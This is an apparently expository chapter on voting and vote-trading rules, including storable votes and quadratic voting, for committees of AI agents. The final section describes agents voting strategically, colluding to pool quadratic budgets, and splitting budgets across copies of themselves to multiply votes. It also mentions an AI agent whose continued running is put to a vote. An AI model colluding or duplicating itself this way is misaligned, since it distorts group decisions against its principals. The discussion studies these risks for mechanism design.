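A market for votes can fail, although it seems a natural way to measure intensity because members who care more will pay more. Suppose A, B and C can buy and sell votes on the alert (E) in version 1, using points that are worth the same to all of them. A gains 9 if E passes, B loses 2 and C loses 3. A needs one more vote, and B would sell for 2.5. But once B sells, C's vote can't change the result, so C will sell too, and A has no use for a second vote. At a price below 2, A wants to buy and nobody wants to sell, so no price makes supply equal demand.

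Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, avoided this problem by letting members randomise between buying and selling. Supply then matches demand only on average, and a rationing rule determines who trades. Members in their model don't know which side the others are on or how strongly they care. In the equilibrium they describe, whenever members trade, one of them ends up with a majority of the votes, because a vote is worth buying only for the control it brings.

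Casella and colleagues give an example of a vote market with three members, who value getting their way at 10, 12 and 30. At a price of 3, the first sells their vote, the third buys, and the second buys half the time and sells half the time. If the first two both oppose the third, the third should get control, because 30 is more than their combined 22. But all three would behave the same way if the third member's value were only 15, and the market would then let the third member win even though the other two value the outcome more in total. Casella and colleagues prove that a market does worse than majority rule if the committee is large enough and intensity is unrelated to which side a member is on. In their laboratory markets, one member gained control 80% of the time in small committees once people had some experience.

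### Leaders who trade for a group

An open market changes too many decisions, while trading only between two group leaders changes too few. *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders* (Casella, Palfrey and Turban, 2014) compared the two systems with students at New York University and Caltech. A group with three votes faced a group with two, and each trader had a private value between 1 and 100 for winning. All five members traded for themselves in the open market, while in the leader system each group's leader held all of its votes.

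The larger group wins if nobody trades, so its leader acts as a seller and the other leader as a buyer. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that some worthwhile deals will fail. In this auction, the minority leader's best bid is half its value, and the majority leader refuses any bid below its own value. The minority therefore wins only if its leader values winning at least twice as much as the majority leader does. The table gives the predictions, with welfare as a share of the highest possible total.

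| | Minority wins | Minority should win | Welfare with trading | Welfare without trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders trade | 25% | 50% | 94% | 75% |
| Open market | 52.5% | 22.5% | 84.2% | 95% |

In the second half of the experiment, trading through leaders raised total payoffs in every session, and the open market lowered them in every session. Leaders completed 57% of the deals that would have raised the total, and only 4 of their 91 deals lowered it.

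The comparison favours leaders, though. Each leader had a single random value regardless of the group's size, because adding up the members' values would have cut the predicted share of trades from 25% to 10% and bored the students. This made majority rule look worse, which left more room for improvement. Leaders in the experiment also knew how much winning was worth to their groups. On an AI committee with hidden intensities, the members would have to tell their leader, and would have the usual reason to exaggerate.

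### Results that move with the votes

Vote trading does less harm if decisions aren't all-or-nothing. Suppose a company rolls out a deployment to 60% of users when 60% of the votes favor it. Each vote then changes the result a little, and no single vote decides it.

*Strategic Vote Trading in Power Sharing Systems* (Xefteris and Ziros, 2017) studies members who trade votes for money under a power-sharing rule, where a member's payoff rises in proportion to its side's share of the vote. Members hide both how strongly they care and which side they are on. In this model, trading leaves no member worse off in expectation.

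Jones's model helps explain why. Under majority rule, a swap changes a result only when most outsiders oppose the change. With graded results, a swap has an effect whatever the outsiders want, so it is as likely to help them as to hurt them. Only the traders' gains remain:

group effect = (first trader's gap + second trader's gap) / (number of members)

With 11 members and uniform intensities, the average swap adds 0.061 to the group's total, where under majority rule it subtracts 0.082. (This applies the idea to Jones's symmetric case. Members in the model by Xefteris and Ziros trade for money.)

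But a committee shouldn't adopt graded results just to make trading safe. Without trading, graded results improve on a coin toss by only about 37% as much as majority rule does in the same committee. A six-to-five vote produces a result about halfway between the two sides, and even a nine-to-two vote gives the losing side part of what it wants. Grading makes more sense if members prefer a compromise to an even chance of either extreme.

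Vote buying also works better when intensities are hidden. *Vote Trading under Complete Information* (Xefteris and Ziros, 2017) shows that when everyone's preferences are public, the strongest supporters on each side buy all the other votes between them. The result then depends on how strongly those two members feel, and the group can end up worse off than without trading.

In *Vote Trading in Power-Sharing Systems*, Tsakas, Xefteris and Ziros (2021) tested vote markets in the laboratory. As predicted, trading helped when results were graded and did harm under majority rule. Casella and Macé add that some participants lost in the long run even with graded results.

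### Promises that depend on the outcome

Members can also keep their votes and pay for the result they want. In *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, Lazrak and Zhang (2025) model a committee voting on a single reform that would raise the group's total payoff. Before the vote, any member can promise another a payment that is due only if the reform passes, or only if it fails. Coalitions of any size can add promises, but nobody can withdraw one without the recipient's consent. Lazrak and Zhang prove that stable sets of promises always exist and that the reform passes under all of them.

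In version 1, A could win B's vote for E by promising slightly more than 2 points. But C would lose 3 if E passed, so it could offer B a better deal for voting no. A can prevent this by promising 2 points to B and 3 to C if E passes, which still leaves A with a gain of 4. In version 2, E is worth only 3 to A, so A would lose by promising those 5 points, and E fails. C has to promise A 1 point if E fails, so that A has nothing to gain from offering B points for its vote. The committee gets both versions right because C takes part in the bargaining, which it doesn't do when A and B swap votes.

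Software could enforce such promises by holding the points until the committee has voted. If members can withdraw their promises, there may be no stable arrangement. Lazrak and Zhang show this for a majority-rule committee whose three members value a reform at −3, 2 and 2. The members keep withdrawing promises to anyone whose vote no longer matters.

The main result depends on everyone knowing what the reform is worth to everyone else. If intensities were hidden, A wouldn't know that it needed to promise 5 points, and some worthwhile deals would probably fail, as in other bargaining with private information.

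### One bonus vote

In 2005 the economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes, which need neither money nor a trading partner. Members save votes from decisions that matter less to them and use them on decisions that matter more. In a large electorate, most people would do best to put all their votes on one decision. Casella and the statistician Andrew Gelman therefore simplified the rule in 2008, giving everyone one regular vote on each decision and a single bonus vote to add to whichever decision they choose.

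Casella and Macé report that giving each member a bonus vote raises expected welfare above majority rule in a large electorate, for any bonus vote weight and any distribution of intensities. The result assumes that members' values are independent and that neither side of a proposal tends to be larger or to care more. The share of supporters must also vary unpredictably from one proposal to the next.

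A bonus vote and a swap both give a member two votes on the decision it cares about more, but a member with a bonus vote still has one vote on the other decision, while a trader has none. This is why the bonus vote helps and the swap does harm. If intensities are uniformly distributed, the stronger of a member's two intensities averages 2/3 and the weaker averages 1/3, so two votes to one is the right ratio and two to none exaggerates the difference.

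The effect can be calculated for a large committee whose members are equally likely to take either side. The advantage of voting over tossing a coin is proportional to:

(average of votes × intensity) / √(average of votes²)

The table compares several rules for two proposals with uniform, independent intensities. It extends the approximation used earlier for trading by a whole committee.

| Rule | Advantage over a coin toss, with majority rule = 100 |
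|---|---|
| One vote on each proposal | 100 |
| Random pairs swap votes when their priorities differ | 95 |
| Everyone moves both votes to one proposal | 94 |
| One regular vote on each, plus one bonus vote | 105 |
| Quadratic voting with voices, if everyone is sincere | 108 |
| Votes exactly equal to intensities | 115 |

The third row shows why members shouldn't be free to move all their votes, at least in this case. A very heavy bonus vote would have nearly the same effect.

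Smaller committees need a further condition. Casella (2011), in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, considers n members voting on T proposals. If n is even, some weight for the bonus vote always improves on majority rule. If n is odd, a bonus vote that isn't too heavy improves on it when:

(average of a member's highest intensity) / (average intensity) > T(n + 1) / (T(n − 1) + 2)

With two proposals and three members, the right-hand side is 1.33. Uniform intensities also give 1.33 on the left, so the bonus vote does only as well as majority rule. Blind swaps do harm under all three of Jones's symmetric distributions. With 11 members, however, the right-hand side falls to 1.09, and all three distributions exceed it, with ratios of 1.33 for uniform intensities, 1.4 for mostly weak ones and 1.2 for mostly strong ones.

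The bonus vote doesn't work well for A, B and C. A casts two votes for E and one against the deployment (D), while B casts two for D and one against E. If C, which cares equally about both, casts two votes against E and one against D, E fails by three votes to two and D is tied, so a coin toss decides D. The agents vote the same way in both versions because their priorities are the same. Averaged over the coin toss, the group gains 2 in version 1 and loses 1 in version 2.

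The bonus vote is attractive mainly because it is easy to use. Casella proves that if everyone else uses it on their top priority, a member can do no better than to do the same. Members don't need to estimate how the others will vote. In her experiment, people made mistakes but still used the bonus vote disproportionately on the proposal they cared about most, and total payoffs were close to the prediction.

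Errors about priorities also do less damage with a bonus vote than in swaps. In the earlier example, agents mistook their principal's top priority a quarter of the time, which doubled the harm from a swap. In the large committee in the table, the same error rate would lower the bonus vote's score from 105 to about 100, so the committee would still do no worse than under majority rule.

Casella also tested whether a chair who sets the order of votes can exploit the rule. In one equilibrium with three members and two proposals, the chair always puts its top priority first and uses its bonus vote there. The other members then compete for that proposal only if they care about it at least 1.5 times as much as about the second. This lowers each of the other members' expected payoff by about 1%. In the laboratory, the chair's control made no real difference. A program that schedules decisions for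 an AI committee would therefore have less power under this rule than when agents trade favours in sequence.

### A quota on strong claims

The economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein published a more ambitious scheme in 2007. Each member says how strongly it feels about every decision, but its answers as a whole must match the known distribution of its intensities. In the earlier example, an agent cares strongly about one alert in ten, so its quota would be exactly 10 strong claims in every 100 alerts. If it exaggerated about a minor alert, it would have one fewer claim for a serious one.

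The committee can then choose the side with the larger total of stated intensities. Casella and Macé explain that as the number of decisions grows without limit, the outcome approaches full efficiency without payments. They admire the result but say it isn't meant for practical use. The result requires values to be independent across members and decisions, and their distribution to stay the same from one decision to the next.

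An AI committee could come closer to these conditions than a legislature, because it might handle thousands of similar alerts. Out of 100 alerts, the number an agent cares about will typically differ from the expected 10 by about 3. Out of 10,000, it will differ from the expected 1,000 by about 30, so the typical mismatch between the quota and the agent's real concerns shrinks from 30% of the quota to 3%.

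A cyberattack would break the pattern by making many alerts serious at once, and the agent would run out of strong claims when it most needed them. Several agents would probably also react to the same attack, so their values wouldn't be independent. The quota, like Jones's trading fee, works only if the designer knows the distribution. For example, an agent that cares strongly about 20% of alerts but has a 10% quota must describe half of its serious concerns as minor.

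### Quadratic voting with voices

In the original form of quadratic voting, members buy votes with money, and v votes cost v² dollars, so the first vote costs $1, the second $3 and the third $5. A member keeps buying until the next vote would cost more than it is worth to them. If every extra vote has the same chance of changing the result, members buy votes in proportion to their intensities, and the side with more at stake wins. In a laboratory test that Casella and Macé describe, 90% of groups that had used a rule of this kind preferred it to majority rule. But a richer member buys more votes than a poorer one who cares equally.

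Voices avoid this problem by giving everyone the same budget of points, which have no other use. If the budget is 1, the squares of a member's votes must add up to 1, and a sincere member casts:

votes on a decision = (intensity on that decision) / √(sum of its squared intensities)

In version 1, A's intensities are 9 and 2, so it casts 9/√85, or 0.98 votes, for E and 0.22 against D. B casts 0.22 against E, and C casts 0.71 against each proposal. The total on E is 0.98 − 0.22 − 0.71, or +0.05, so E passes. In version 2, the total is 0.83 − 0.55 − 0.71, or −0.43, so E fails. D has the same total as E in each version. Sincere voting therefore passes the two proposals only in the version where they help the group. Neither majority rule nor a simple swap does this.

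But the agents have reasons not to be sincere. The table shows the total vote on each proposal and the effect on the group under four patterns of voting.

| How agents spend their budgets | E, version 1 | D, version 1 | Group, version 1 | E, version 2 | D, version 2 | Group, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sincere | +0.05 | +0.05 | +8 | −0.43 | −0.43 | 0 |
| C spends everything against E | −0.24 | +0.76 | +4 | −0.72 | +0.28 | −2 |
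| C spends 59% against E and 41% against D | −0.01 | +0.12 | +4 | −0.49 | −0.36 | 0 |
| A and B each back both proposals equally | +0.71 | +0.71 | +8 | +0.71 | +0.71 | −4 |

In version 1, C can defeat E by spending its whole budget against it. C then loses 3 instead of 6, but the group gains 4 instead of 8. In version 2, the same move leaves C worse off because it lets D pass. If C can't see the other agents' intensities and thinks the two versions are equally likely, it gains nothing on average from the move.

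C can do better by spending 59% of its budget against E and 41% against D, which defeats E in version 1 and still defeats both proposals in version 2. C can calculate this split if it knows both versions, even if it doesn't know which one it is in. Hiding intensities therefore gives the rule little protection against an agent that can do this calculation.

Equal budgets also hide how much each agent has at stake overall. Suppose C lost 30 instead of 3 from each proposal in version 1. It would cast the same votes, both proposals would pass, and the group would end up 46 worse off. Even with C's original stakes, sincere voting passes the two proposals only if A and B each value their favourite at more than about 7.5, although the group benefits whenever those values are above 5.

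In 2020 Casella and Macé knew of no rigorous analysis of quadratic voting across several elections, a setting that *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) has since addressed. Casella and Macé sketch a simple model in which quadratic voting maximises welfare if there are many decisions and voters believe that every extra vote matters equally. They suggest that human voters may act on this belief because they miss the complications.

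Casella and Macé describe a study of real political preferences in which about 600 Californians voted on four propositions intended for the 2016 ballot. Some had a bonus vote, and others used a simplified quadratic rule that let them choose among four votes of weight 1, three of 1.2, two of 1.5 or one of 2. Participants also divided 100 points among the propositions by importance. In simulated elections based on their answers, both rules achieved 80% to 99% of the possible improvement over random decisions, compared with 72% to 95% for majority rule.

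The quadratic rule was better at registering strong minority views, but it also produced inefficient minority victories more often when majority rule already worked well. Because everyone had the same 100 points, the study couldn't show whether some people had more at stake overall.

### Agents that can calculate, collude and be copied

*Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) gives equations that a voter who knows how the other votes are distributed can use to divide a quadratic voting budget optimally. Few people would solve them before voting, but an AI agent with a code tool could, so the difficulty of strategic voting is less likely to keep AI voters sincere. The bonus vote is less vulnerable to this problem because the best strategy in Casella's equilibrium is also the obvious one.

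However, language models don't always calculate their votes carefully. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem in which a member's own interest conflicted with the group's. Models chose one of the options 4.3% of the time under one description of the problem and 68.8% of the time under a logically equivalent one. A principal can't assume that an agent will find the best strategy, or that an agent that fails to find it will vote sincerely.

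*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) gives a model preferences, a voting rule and information about the other voters, then tests whether the model votes sincerely or finds a false ballot that gets it a better result. The paper also varies whether the instructions ask for sincere, strategic, civic or expert voting. A principal could run the same kind of test with the rule and instructions it plans to use.

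Collusion is a more serious problem, because it brings logrolling back. Casella and Macé give an example in which two members want the same results on two issues but have different priorities. Each plans to buy 2 votes on its favourite issue with 4 voices. If each instead buys 1 vote on each issue, using 1 voice per vote, both issues still get 2 votes and each member saves 2 voices.

A and B can use the same trick even though they disagree. If each spends half its budget on votes for E and half on votes for D, together they cast 1.41 votes for each proposal. C can cast at most 1 vote against either, so both pass. In version 2 the group then loses 4, as it would after an ordinary swap. The same deal works with bonus votes, where A and B together cast three votes for each proposal and C can cast at most two against either. Hiding each agent's ballot from the others would make such deals harder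 for the agents to enforce, and the principal could still see every vote.

One agent can also collude with copies of itself. Suppose an agent's quadratic voting budget buys one vote. If it splits the budget equally among nine copies, each copy's ninth of the points buys a third of a vote, so together they cast three votes. Splitting a bonus vote gains nothing unless the designer gives every copy a new one. Under either rule, the designer should attach votes and budgets to a role or a principal, not to each running copy.

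In a related design for human voters, one person posing as several could reverse the result. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people an AI agent affects decide whether it keeps running. They contribute points for or against, and each side's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its individual contributions. Five supporters who give 4 points each produce a total of 100, while one opponent who gives 36 produces only 36. If that opponent could pose as nine people giving 4 points each, the opposing total would rise to 324 and the agent would stop. Chandra and colleagues assume that another system verifies that each voter is a distinct human, and they give the AI agent no points of its own.

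One clear advantage of AI committees is that the designer can set unequal budgets. If each agent's budget equals the sum of its squared intensities, its sincere votes equal its intensities. In version 1, A and B would get 85 voices each and C would get 18. The total on E would be 9 − 2 − 3 = +4, which is the group's gain. In version 2, with budgets of 13, 13 and 18, the total would be −2. Over many decisions, a designer could base the budgets on how much each role usually has at stake, without knowing what each decision is worth to it. The agents shouldn't report their own stakes, because each would gain by overstating them.

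No published experiment seems to have given language models private stakes and a budget of votes to spread across several decisions. The closest systems use budgets to choose the best answer to one question. In *Mixture-of-Models* (2026), each model divides 100 points among its peers' answers, and the system takes the square root of each answer's share. An answer that gets all 100 points from one model scores 1, but if the model gives 25 points to each of four answers, each scores 0.5. Kaesberg also has agents divide points among rival answers, but uses a budget of 10 and no square roots.

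These models are meant to share a goal, so it would make more sense to weight their votes by measured accuracy. A test for agents with private values would need to give them different stakes, hide each agent's stakes from the others, and compare the group's total payoff under each rule, with and without communication.
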